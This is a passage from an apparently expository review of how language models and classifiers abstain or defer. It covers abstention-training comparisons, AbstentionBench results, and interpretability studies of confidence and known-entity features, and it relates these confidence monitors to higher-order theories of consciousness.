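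Token log-probability is a weak baseline. The reported figures imply that Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models, initially answered about 40% of TriviaQA questions wrong. Rejecting questions at random would therefore give a rejection precision of about 40%, and token log-probability reached only 44%. If a study compared abstention training with this score alone, the training would appear to add an ability that semantic entropy provides without training.

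If most of the advantage comes from better answers, developers can train for those directly. Zhang and colleagues call this "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select" (TAPS). They first train the model with a right-or-wrong reward and no option to abstain, then fit a confidence score to it and apply a threshold. They compared TAPS with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, a method that adjusts the incentive to abstain during training. All four methods started from the same models and used the same data. The table gives average selective risk at the coverage of each method compared with TAPS, using a probe as the confidence score. In this comparison, TruthRL uses its usual reward of 0 for abstaining.

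| Rival | Rival's risk | Probe on the starting model | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 24.77% | 20.86% |
| TruthRL | 26.93% | 31.46% | 26.04% |
| UCPO | 31.96% | 26.14% | 22.55% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than even a probe on the starting model, which had no extra training. TruthRL beat that probe easily but did slightly worse than TAPS. TAPS led by an average of 1.5 points across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, and it won 17 of 27 comparisons. It led R-Tuning by 8.1 points and UCPO by 9.4.

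TAPS's lead over TruthRL came entirely from one model, Qwen3-8B, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. TAPS was 5.05 points better with that model and an average of 0.30 points worse with the other two. These results show that a separate rejector can compete with abstention training, but not that it is generally better.

Training for accuracy raised it by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but often made the model's own confidence signals less informative, especially for Llama-3.1-8B. Probes were less affected because Zhang and colleagues fitted a new one to each trained model.

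The tests covered only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answering short factual questions from memory. Each model was also trained and tested on the same data set, which favours probes because they often fail on new kinds of task. Another language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 91% of a sample of 300.

The result was different when models had to choose between solving a problem and passing it to a stronger system. The best of the models that Yang and colleagues retrained to assess themselves learned to make this choice through reinforcement learning. For one small model on mathematics, the trained choice scored 0.80 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for semantic entropy and 0.78 for a simpler measure of agreement among five answers. The trained model also needed less computation, because it did not have to solve the problem five times before deciding. Part of the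 difference may come from the definition of success, which counted a problem as solvable if any of five attempts was right.

### Coverage fixed by training

With selective answering, an engineer can raise the confidence threshold for a hospital and lower it for a quiz. In a model trained to abstain, however, training fixes the coverage, which is the share of questions the model answers. Adding a threshold can make it answer fewer questions but not more, because it has produced no answers to the questions it declines.

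In theory, a developer could train a separate model for each use by changing the reward for abstaining. If that reward is *b*, with +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the break-even confidence is (1 + *b*)/2. Values of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 should therefore give thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. But when Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with these three values, coverage differed by less than five percentage points across them in eight of the nine combinations of model and data set.

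This might mean only that few questions had a confidence between 25% and 75%. A further test with Qwen2.5-7B makes that explanation less likely. When abstaining earned a reward of −1, the same as a mistake, the model answered almost everything. Raising the reward to −0.9 should have made it decline only questions with less than a 5% chance of success. Instead, coverage dropped abruptly, then changed little and in no consistent direction as the reward rose to 0. The trained models were evidently not applying the break-even rule to a stable estimate of their confidence.

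### Questions that have no answer

Most of these experiments used questions with known answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models abstain when a question has no definite answer. In one example, a dog owner who knows a drug's dose per kilogram asks how much to give but does not mention the dog's weight. The benchmark combines 20 data sets and has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones that rest on false premises, depend on opinion or leave out necessary facts. It also includes answerable questions, to detect models that abstain too much.

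One study tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well, although size usually improves accuracy. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from, even in mathematics and science. When one of them was given more room to reason, it solved more problems but did not recognise more of the unanswerable ones, and on one data set it recognised fewer. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models.

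These scores are for an earlier generation of models, from 2024 and early 2025, but the pattern still supports the incentive argument. Kirichenko and colleagues also followed one open model through its stages of training and found that it abstained less after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

Later work suggests that reasoning does not have to reduce abstention. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports this improvement using questions from AbstentionBench and pairs of school mathematics problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact. Because the complete and incomplete problems were closely matched in difficulty, a model could not do well just by declining hard problems.

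### "I don't know" as one more output

A language model's last layer gives a probability to every possible next token. In a model trained to abstain, the tokens that begin "I don't know" compete for probability with those that begin an answer such as "Hartford". Chow's 1957 diagram similarly had "reject" as an extra output beside the characters. But Chow's machine calculated that output from costs its designer had supplied, whereas the language model has learned when to produce it.

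Because the predictor itself makes the decision to abstain, that decision can draw on all of its internal activations. But those activations also represent the question, so a model may decline because the question is about an obscure politician, without representing anything about its own knowledge. Likewise, it can detect that the dog's weight is missing just by representing the question correctly.

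The training signal depends on the model's own performance. Under TruthRL, one model can learn to answer a question it usually gets right, while another learns to say it does not know because it usually gets that question wrong. RLCR goes further, since its reward is highest when the model's confidence matches its own chance of success. R-Tuning's labels also come from the model's mistakes, but they reflect the model as it was before training. With all three methods, a model could earn the reward or reproduce the label using only features of the question that correlate with errors.

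A model that abstains outright uses its confidence estimate only to choose its response. A model trained with RLCR states its confidence in the text, where it can influence what the model writes next, though the training does not reward this. The model may still not act on the estimate. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed uncertainty while working on an unanswerable question but still gave a definite answer.

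A model trained to abstain uses the same weights to answer and to decide whether to answer, unlike Machine B, which has a separate evaluator that an engineer could delete. Training meant to improve the decision can therefore damage the answers. When Yang and colleagues used supervised learning to train models to output only "solve" or "delegate", the models kept on average 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Models trained with reinforcement learning kept all of it.

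## What drives abstention inside language models

A language model may contain something like an evaluator even if no engineer added one, because training favours whatever reduces a network's errors, and an internal estimate of its own reliability could do that. Probes cannot show whether a model uses such an estimate, so researchers have to change a signal inside the model and see whether the model then abstains more or less often.

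Even a signal that controls abstention may represent a property of the question rather than the model's own state. When a model declines a question about an obscure politician, the signal may represent the rarity of the name or the model's failure to recall anything about the person. Models usually recall little about rare names, so either signal would lead to much the same refusals. Researchers can distinguish the two only by comparing cases in which the questions are equally hard but the model's state differs.

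### From confidence to abstention

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B without training any of them to abstain. They modelled the design on experiments in which animals choose whether to take a test. They took difficult factual questions from SimpleQA and made them multiple choice, with four options each. The models had to reply with a single number, so the results may not carry over to models that reason before answering.

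In Phase 1, the models had to answer, and Kumaran and colleagues measured their confidence in two ways. The first was the probability of the chosen option, after temperature scaling on 1,000 separate questions. The second was verbal confidence: the model reread the question with its own answer and chose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

Phase 2 repeated the same 1,000 questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

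| Model | Right when it had to answer | Abstained when it could | Right among answers given | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74.2% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 67.5% |

The fourth column is calculated from the reported shares of right and wrong answers. The implied threshold is the Phase 1 confidence at which a fitted curve predicts that the model will abstain half the time. This threshold depends on which other variables the curve includes. For GPT-4o, the published coefficients for confidence alone give 56% rather than 77%.

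Difficulty might explain both low confidence and abstention, so Kumaran and colleagues measured how often GPT-4o answered each question correctly over 20 runs with the options shuffled. They also measured how much relevant text a Wikipedia search returned, and summarised each question's meaning in ten numbers. With all of these in the analysis, GPT-4o's Phase 1 confidence had about ten times the effect on abstention of any other variable. But the controls are rough, so some effect of difficulty or topic could remain. GPT-4o's difficulty scores have a correlation of only 0.44 with Gemma's, and the ten numbers capture 23% of the variation in the questions' embeddings.

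Another problem is that the prompt told the models to abstain if they saw no clearly correct answer, and warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. A model could therefore abstain because it judged all four options wrong, which is a judgement about the question.

In Phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues used the same prompt and intervened on Gemma's activations. They took 25 questions on which Gemma gave its answer a much higher probability than abstaining, and 25 on which the two were close. They subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first, then added or subtracted the resulting vector while Gemma worked on 500 other questions, a technique called activation steering. The changes were at most 6% of the typical size of the activations. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions. Averaged over layers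 30 to 40, the rate rose to 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and fell to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

This is good evidence that an internal direction controls whether Gemma abstains, but it is less clear that the direction represents confidence. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from the abstain option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how Gemma turns confidence into a decision. But Gemma always gave the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the abstain option was more probable than the best real answer. The measured shift is a change in the gap between those two probabilities, so it was almost bound to explain the result. They had also used this gap to choose the 50 questions. The direction might therefore represent a general inclination to answer.

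The extra abstentions were not very selective either. Going from the strongest high-confidence push to the strongest low-confidence one cut the share of questions answered from 93% to 33.5%, but only raised accuracy on the answered questions from 53.7% to 59.2%.

In Phase 4, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which varied from 0 to 100%. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose and less on questions where their Phase 1 confidence had been high. None followed the rule exactly. A model with 80% confidence should start abstaining when the threshold passes 80%, but at that confidence GPT-4o abstained half the time when the threshold was 46%, and DeepSeek when it was 76%. Gemma hardly abstained with the original prompt, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that worked best.

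### What the activations add

Verbal confidence was worse than output probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 compared with 0.63 to 0.75. Yet in all four models, adding it improved the prediction of abstention, even when output probability and the other variables were already included. Kumaran and colleagues consider this consistent with a second-order evaluation in Fleming and Daw's sense (Daw worked on both papers), because the model has to judge an answer it gave earlier, but they say it does not establish one. As with P(True), the model could judge someone else's answer in the same way. A tendency to hedge on unfamiliar topics might also lower verbal confidence and increase abstention, which would explain why verbal confidence helps predict abstention despite being a poor guide to errors.

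The two kinds of confidence may have a common source. Linear probes predicted both from Gemma's Phase 1 activations at the last token before its answer, but neither from its activations at the end of the question, before the options. The signal therefore reflects more than the familiarity of the topic, although it could still reflect how easy the options are to tell apart.

Another probe at the same position, trained to predict whether Gemma's answer would be right, reached an AUROC of only 0.59. Kumaran and colleagues then removed the part of its output that the two confidence measures already captured. The remainder predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.51, which is about chance. They conclude that Gemma's decision to abstain does not use privileged information about correctness beyond what its confidence reflects.

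This result does not rule out privileged self-knowledge. The probe found so little information about correctness that it is a weak test of whether Gemma uses such information. Gemma might also have privileged access to its own confidence even though that confidence is often misplaced, just as a person can be directly aware of feeling sure and still be wrong.

The activations were much more informative about abstention. Together, the two confidence measures predicted it with an AUROC of 0.72. After controlling for both, the activations still reached 0.77, and also controlling for the probabilities of all four options lowered this only to 0.75. Replacing the option probabilities with difficulty, topic and search results as controls also gave 0.75. Gemma had no option to abstain when Kumaran and colleagues recorded these activations, so the signal was present before the choice arose. They leave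 open what it represents, which could be an assessment of Gemma's own reliability or a judgement that none of the options fits.

### Known and unknown names

Other researchers have found signals that are easier to interpret. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. They worked mainly with the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and reproduced the findings in Llama 3.1 8B.

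They analysed the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks them down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For all four types, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one feature was active on LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another on the made-up player Wilson Brown and the film title "20 Angry Men".

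Ferrando and colleagues then changed these features in the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model and asked it 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost every time. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly, and changing the weights so that no layer could write to the unknown-name direction reduced them greatly. The effects were weaker in the other two models. The steering was also much stronger than in the confidence experiment, at about twice the size of the activations.

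The features came from the base model, before chat training. The network apparently formed them while learning to predict text, and chat training then linked them to refusals.

These features also affect how the model recalls facts. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the features that best separate known from unknown names appear around layer 9. Attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, retrieve facts about the name in later layers, including layers 18 and 20. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made these heads attend less to the name, even for known names. The feature cannot reflect whether this retrieval succeeds, because the retrieval happens later. It might reflect how much information earlier layers have attached to the name, or only how familiar the name is.

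A separate feature in an earlier Gemma chat model predicted wrong answers before the model gave them, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature is active on sentences about undisclosed or uncertain facts, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. It may therefore represent the answer as unknown in general, rather than unknown to this model.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. Features that promote a "can't answer" response are active by default, and features for known names and known answers suppress them. They tested the circuit by strengthening or weakening groups of features:

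| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? (an invented name) | Known-name and known-answer features strengthened | Named a seemingly random sport |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Known-answer features weakened | Sometimes gave a reply such as "Underspecified" |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Unknown-name features strengthened | Did not refuse |
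| Name a paper by Josh Batson | Known-answer features strengthened | Made up an answer |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Known-name and known-answer features weakened | Eventually declined to answer |

The third result did not fit the proposed circuit. Lindsey and colleagues also needed strong interventions to get clear effects, and they think they have found only part of the mechanism. More generally, their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

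The Karpathy question supports the familiarity reading. Without any intervention, the model answered with a famous image recognition paper that Karpathy did not write. Several known-name and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. If these features tracked successful recall, they should have been off, so they were apparently responding to the familiar name.

All these models date from 2024. Steering Gemma 3, a newer model, shows that an internal direction can control abstention there too, but not whether that direction works through features for known and unknown names.

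### Neurons that lower confidence

A model can also lower its confidence by spreading probability over more words. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines neurons that cause this in the last layer of GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. These entropy neurons write to directions that have almost no direct effect on the output layer, so they hardly favour any particular word. But just before the output layer, the network divides all its activations by their overall size. An active entropy neuron increases that size, which shrinks every logit. If three words have logits of 4, 2 and 0, halving them lowers the top probability from 0.87 to 0.67 without changing the order. In effect, this is temperature scaling with a temperature that varies from one predicted word to the next.

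Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons at their average activity. For entropy neurons, this changed how widely the model spread its probability but rarely changed the predicted word. When they gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy, the model became much more confident during the copy because it could predict each word from the original passage. Limiting one entropy neuron to its average activity during the original passage lowered entropy during the copy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence. Disabling three attention heads that detect repetition brought the neuron's activity close to its earlier level.

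In this case the neuron responds to repetition, a property of the text. It slightly worsens correct predictions and limits the penalty for confident mistakes. A network can learn this hedge just by predicting text, without representing how reliable it is on the current input. Stolfo and colleagues studied word predictions rather than refusals, so their results do not show whether these neurons affect abstention.

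### Same question, different model

Comparing two models on the same question holds difficulty fixed. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes such a test. If a model has privileged access to its own state, it should judge that state better than another model given the same prompt and output.

Models have often failed tests of whether they can predict their own correctness better than another model can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's exam answers were right. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. Qwen may have done better because it knew more of the answers, so the paper repeated the test with the answers hidden. It still concluded that models have little privileged knowledge of their own correctness.

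Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that comparing probes across models can hide the advantage of using a model's own activations. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or another model's on the same question. With Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, a model's own activations gave no clear advantage on the full test sets. But two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a probe on Llama's activations could use signs of Llama's success to predict Qwen's.

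They then scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5%, in all nine combinations of model and data set. There was still no advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage grew in the later layers, as it would if the activations reflected each model's own recall.

The 5% probably overstates the advantage. On these questions, any sign that Llama succeeds indicates that Qwen fails, which causes errors in a probe that learned to associate one model's success with the other's. But if both models' activations carried the same information about the question, this would affect the outside probe no more than the other probe. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that the activations contain something specific to each model.

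This information might still not be a representation of the model's own state. A model that has learned a fact well may activate it more strongly, and a probe can measure that strength. The strength differs between models, but it is part of the first-order state. Ashuach and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models' internal states looked the same whether the recalled fact was right or wrong. The signal may therefore show that recall happened but not whether it was reliable.

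*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanation of its answer helped predict the first model's behaviour more than an explanation by another model that had given the same answer, even if the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some access to what drives their behaviour, but not necessarily to whether their answers are right.

None of these studies combines the comparison between models with an intervention on refusals. Researchers could choose some names that only Gemma can recall and others that only Llama can. If the known-name features reflect each model's own recall, they should differ between the models on the same name, and changing a model's features should change its refusals. If they reflect only how common a name is, the features in both models should respond similarly.

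### An evaluator that nobody added

All the signals in these experiments depend on the model's internal activations, unlike a separate rejector that reads only the image. However, every component of a language model after the first layer also depends on them. The harder part of the first question is whether a signal carries information about the model's state or only about the question the model was asked, and so far only the comparisons between models have tested this directly.

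Unlike Machine B's small network, these signals did not require labels marking the model's answers as right or wrong. Training to predict text was enough to produce the entropy neurons and the features for known and unknown names. Later training may have taught the models when to refuse, but the feature that drives refusals in Gemma 2 existed before that training.

Some of these signals affect more of the model's behavior than confidence scores do in most of the designs so far. In Gemma 2, the features for known and unknown names affect refusals, attention to the name and, slightly, the reply when someone asks whether the model is sure it knows the name. Removing the unknown-name direction can make the model refuse less often. Unlike deleting Machine B's small network, this could also change the answers, because the same direction influences how later layers retrieve facts.

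## What higher-order theories require and which designs meet it

A confidence head on an image classifier and the known-name features in Gemma 2 both carry some information about whether an answer is likely to be right. Whether either is a higher-order state depends on the higher-order theory, because the theories differ on what such a state must represent and how the rest of the system must use it.

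### Three versions of the theory

In Rosenthal's theory, the higher-order state is a thought with a content such as "I, myself, am seeing red". In a 2025 encyclopedia entry, Josh Weisberg and Rosenthal add two conditions to the transitivity principle. First, the awareness has to seem direct. Someone who learns from a friend that they are jealous becomes aware of the jealousy, but that may not make it conscious. Second, people have to be aware of themselves as being in the state. Awareness of another person's anger does not make the anger conscious, however direct the awareness seems.

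The higher-order thought can be mistaken. Suppose someone's visual system registers green, but they have the thought "I, myself, am seeing red". On this theory, they experience seeing red, and they would have the same experience if they were in no visual state at all. Critics find the last case incoherent, because it involves a conscious experience without any state that is conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that consciousness is the way our mental lives appear to us, and that appearances can be wrong. They cite change blindness, in which people can be aware of seeing an object as it was before it changed, even though their visual system has already registered the change.

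Nearly all the evidence about confidence heads concerns their accuracy, but Rosenthal's theory requires output that specifies the state and ascribes it to someone. On this theory, a component with such output could make the digit reader's state conscious even if it misreported that state much of the time. An error predictor with a perfect AUROC would not meet the requirement if it output only a confidence such as 0.55, which neither specifies that the state is one of seeing a 4 nor ascribes the state to anyone.

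Hakwan Lau's perceptual reality monitoring theory gives the higher-order state a definite function. As Michel explains in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, neurons that respond to faces also fire at random, and sensory activity can come from memory or expectation as well as from the eyes. The brain therefore needs a mechanism, the discriminator, to separate activity that reflects the world from activity it generated itself. The discriminator probably uses cues such as how far the activity rises above the usual noise, whether it changes with the person's intentions, and how predictable it is.

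The discriminator's output works like a pointer in programming, which refers to a place in memory without copying what is stored there. If the activity for a red dot is at address 101, the output means "101 reflects the world as it is right now". The pointer goes to a general system for forming beliefs, which then has a strong disposition to believe that there is a red dot, even if someone says there isn't. On Michel's account, a perception is conscious when the belief system receives such a pointer to it, and unconscious otherwise. In blindsight, damage to the visual cortex weakens both signals and noise. If the discriminator is still set for the old noise level, it will classify real signals as noise.

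Weisberg and Rosenthal doubt that the pointer makes anyone aware of the state it refers to, because it does not describe that state. They also find it tempting to treat the pointer as the brain's way of implementing a higher-order thought, but say it is unclear what would decide the matter. *Understanding the Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness* (Brown, Lau and LeDoux, 2019) lists the differences between Rosenthal's theory and Lau's. Rosenthal's higher-order thoughts require concepts, and his theory assumes little about what consciousness is for. Lau's higher-order states are "mere indexes" whose function is to help form justified beliefs.

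Stephen Fleming proposed higher-order state space theory in 2020. It assumes that the brain has a generative model of how perceptual activity arises. In the theory, awareness is a higher-level state in this model that signals the probability that the perceptual system is representing a particular content. Fleming presents this as an account of why people report being aware of things, and suggests that such states are necessary for consciousness. These states differ from confidence in a classification. The wet 4 is clearly visible but ambiguous, so a machine built on Fleming's theory could be nearly certain that it is representing a mark of that shape and still be unsure which digit it is.

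### Four indicators and a blueprint

Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, turned several theories into lists of properties to look for in machines. Fleming and Michel were among the 19 authors. They adopted computational functionalism as a working assumption, and drew four indicators from Lau's and Fleming's theories:

- HOT-1: perception modules that are generative, top-down or noisy, so that their activity can have more than one source.
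- HOT-2: metacognitive monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise.
- HOT-3: agency guided by a general system for forming beliefs and selecting actions, with a strong disposition to update beliefs in line with the monitor's output.
- HOT-4: sparse and smooth coding that produces a "quality space".

HOT-2 is the main condition. HOT-4 comes from a separate theory about why experiences feel as they do. According to that theory, red feels more like pink than like green because red is harder to tell apart from pink. Butlin and colleagues think a system is more likely to be conscious the more indicators it has. The 2025 follow-up, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, also uses indicators to adjust the probability that a system is conscious.

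Butlin and colleagues also sketch how an engineer could build such a system. They knew of no attempt to build one, but thought standard methods were enough for most of the work. A first-order network takes in sensory data, top-down signals or both, and forms perceptual representations in a series of layers. Separate second-order networks each take the activations of one first-order layer as input and output the probability that the layer's representation is veridical, meaning true of the world.

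ConfidNet's first stage, which reads a classifier's activations, fits this description closely. A correctness probe also fits if an engineer leaves it attached.

The sketch doesn't specify how to train the second-order networks. If the system sometimes gets feedback on whether its representations were accurate, the networks can learn from it. That feedback could come from averaging noisy representations over time, comparing sight with hearing, or moving and checking whether the scene changes as it should. Without feedback, a second-order network could learn to predict the next perceptual state from past ones and treat badly predicted states as less likely to be real. Butlin and colleagues also suggest training it as a model of the world, or as the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which learns to detect fake data produced by another network.

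The numbers then serve as "real" tags for a higher-level network, which could be a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer compares a query with each available item and gives more weight to items that match. Butlin and colleagues propose multiplying each match score by the item's tag. Suppose two percepts match a query with scores of 2.0 and 1.5. Without tags, the softmax function gives them 62% and 38% of the weight. If their tags are 0.2 and 0.9, the scores become 0.4 and 1.35, and the weights become 28% and 72%. Even a tag of 0 would leave the first percept with 21%, so excluding it would require applying the tags after the softmax. The higher-level network cannot alter the tags, so its other knowledge cannot cancel their influence, much as knowing about an optical illusion does not make it go away.

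Machine B, the digit reader with a small added network, has a modest version of this arrangement. Its postcode checker gives less weight to digits with low scores and cannot change those scores. But the checker only compares digits with a list, so Machine B has nothing like a general system for forming beliefs.

### Right answers and real perceptions

The last layer of a digit classifier represents, for example, "this is a 4", which is veridical exactly when 4 is the right answer. A confidence head on that layer therefore does what the blueprint describes, if the blueprint is read literally. It does so only for the last layer, because engineers have labels for digits but not for the edges and curves that earlier layers represent.

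The monitor in Lau's theory has to keep internally generated activity from passing as perception, which suggests a different target from error prediction. Suppose the digit reader also receives the name of the town, which makes it favor some digits over others. On one envelope, it reads the wet 4 as a 9. A good error predictor should give this answer a low score, but a discriminator should mark the activity as perception because it comes from real ink. On another envelope, the rain has washed a digit away completely. The town's name alone activates "4", which is the digit the writer wrote. If such guesses are usually right, an error predictor should give the answer a high score, but a discriminator should mark the activity as internally generated.

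Most image classifiers have no imagination or internal noise for a discriminator to filter out, because their activations are a fixed function of the image. They therefore lack HOT-1. Novelty detectors look for unusual activity, but that doesn't make them closer to a discriminator than error predictors are, because unusual activity can be caused by something really in the image, such as the G in the Canadian postcode.

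None of the three theories requires separate training, which mainly makes an evaluator easier for an engineer to find and delete. Some of the methods Butlin and colleagues suggest train both networks together. Rosenthal requires a distinct higher-order state, but one network can be in two states at once. Self-representational theorists drop that requirement and hold that the awareness is part of the conscious state itself.

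Estimating confidence does not by itself make an evaluator the kind that higher-order theories require. Rosenthal distinguishes higher-order awareness from metacognition, and Brown and colleagues report that most proponents of these theories do not equate consciousness with metacognition or confidence. People are usually conscious of rating their confidence, whereas the higher-order states in these theories are usually unconscious. Many higher-order theorists therefore consider a report such as "I see a red square" better evidence of a conscious state than a confidence rating.

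Experimenters use confidence ratings to study consciousness partly because the two may share mechanisms in the brain. Activity in the prefrontal cortex seems to be important for conscious perception, and magnetic stimulation that alters this activity also affects confidence judgments. Brown and colleagues suggest that metacognition may have evolved first and that consciousness later came to use the same machinery. Michel considers the opposite possibility, that the brain reuses parts of the discriminator to rate confidence, but calls it speculative. On either account, confidence is a guide to consciousness in humans because of how human brains work. An engineer who adds a confidence head to a classifier reproduces the confidence judgment but has no similar reason to expect the machinery for consciousness to come with it.

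### Removing the monitor

*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* examined what happens when an agent loses its monitor. The agents move around a small simulated grid. When a degraded cue of one of two types appears, the agent has to go to the matching response zone. On half the trials, it also gives a confidence between 0 and 1. A confidence above 0.5 counts as a bet, which wins a point if the choice is right and loses one if it is wrong. At 0.5 or below, the agent neither wins nor loses a point.

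Each agent has a workspace, which is a short-term store with four slots, and a self-model, which is a module with no direct view of the grid. The self-model takes in 89 numbers: 64 from the agent's recurrent memory, 16 from the workspace, 7 scores for the possible actions and 2 measures of uncertainty. The agents learned to act by imitating a program that had access to the right answers. The confidence output was trained on labels that recorded whether the agent's own intended choice was right. After training, the paper's author, Yin Jun Phua, replaced the self-model's output with zeros and changed nothing else.

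Phua tested 20 agents, trained from different random starting points, with and without the self-model. Average accuracy was 88.5% with it and 88.2% without it. Without the self-model, the average AUROC of the agents' confidence fell from 0.92 to 0.50, which is chance, and their stated confidence stayed near 0.54 whatever they had seen. Phua compares this with blindsight.

The architecture made this result almost inevitable. The confidence output read only from the self-model, so it could not vary once that input was set to zeros. The part that chose actions bypassed the self-model, so removing the self-model could not have changed accuracy much. Phua calls the result a double dissociation, but that would also require damage that lowers accuracy and spares confidence. In the other lesion test, Phua removed the workspace and kept the self-model, and the AUROC fell to 0.49.

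A better test of higher-order theory would let the confidence output read the workspace directly. If it then did as well as before, an agent would not need a second representation of its own state to judge its choices. The evidence is mixed. The self-model predicted which choices were correct 5.1 AUROC points better than a standard statistical summary did. But in one agent that never learned useful confidence, a linear probe on the workspace did better than the self-model.

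Another experiment in the paper bears on whether a monitor helps an agent act. Agents with only a workspace fell to 75% accuracy when Phua added noise to the workspace about 4% as large as the signal. Agents with a self-model stayed above 75% even with noise at 50%. But they did so with the self-model switched off and bypassed, so its output cannot be the whole explanation.

### The designs compared

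The table sets the main designs against what the theories require. "Gate" means the step that gives or withholds the answer.

| Design | What it reads | What its output represents | Separate from the predictor? | What uses the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | The highest class probability | How likely the input is to belong to that class | Only the cut-off | The gate |
| Selection head | Activations it shares with the predictor | Which inputs are worth answering | Separate layers, trained jointly | The gate, and the predictor during training |
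| Deferral rule | The input, activations or output probabilities | Who is more likely to be right | Sometimes | The choice of who answers |
| Confidence head or probe | Usually the predictor's activations | How likely the answer is to be right | Yes | The gate (head) or researchers (probe) |
| Abstention-trained language model | Its own activations and earlier text | Either a feature of the question or its own chance of success | No | The reply and any later text |
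| Second-order wagering network | The first network's states, or a comparison of its input and output | Those states, or whether the answer is right | Yes | The bet |

The softmax response is high when one class stands out from the others, but it doesn't compare any class with a normal level of noise. An image of pure static could therefore get a high score, just as the G in the Canadian postcode could. This counts against the argument, which someone might base on Michel, that even the softmax threshold is a crude discriminator. Michel thinks the most important cue for telling perception from noise is probably how far a signal stands out.

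The selection head fits the blueprint better than its joint training might suggest, because it reads the network's shared activations and returns one number. It doesn't respond to changes in the prediction head, but this matters less for Lau's theory, in which the monitor judges perceptual activity rather than the final answer. The main obstacle is again the training target, since the selection head is trained to identify images worth answering rather than activity that reflects the outside world.

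Higher-order theories hold that a state is conscious only if people are aware of themselves as being in it. Deferral rules fail this requirement because an estimate of the accuracy of the clerk who takes the deferred cases is about someone else. A rule inside a cascade avoids that objection because both models are part of the same system, but it need not represent the state of either model.

Confidence heads and probes share a row because they can have exactly the same structure. Unlike a head that controls a gate, however, a probe that a researcher fits afterwards is not part of the machine, so its output cannot be the machine's awareness of anything.

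The abstention-trained language model is the hardest to classify. Chandaria and colleagues find no separate metacognitive system in current language models, because the same process that generates the reasoning also generates any comment on it. They cite studies from 2024 in which a model's statements of uncertainty did not reliably track its actual uncertainty. This is evidence that the model does not fit the blueprint, which has separate monitoring networks, but it may still satisfy Rosenthal's theory, which requires only a distinct state. They also describe newer evidence that models have some access to their internal states, though this access is unreliable and depends on context. Within a conversation, for example, models track the character they are presenting, and editing the stored activations involved changes their statements about what they are.

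A language model's output also has the widest potential use of any in the table, because whatever the model writes can affect everything it writes afterwards. Chandaria and colleagues describe work from 2026 that found a small set of representations available to many later computations within a single pass through the network. Researchers disagree about how closely this resembles a global workspace, a store that broadcasts information throughout a system. If a reliability signal belonged to this set, much of the model could use it. The experiments on abstention show only that certain signals affect refusals and, in one model, attention to a name.

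It is also unclear what would count as perception in a language model. Distinguishing the user's words from the model's own would be one analogue of distinguishing perception from imagination. P(True), in which a model judges whether a proposed answer is true, does not require the model to make that distinction.

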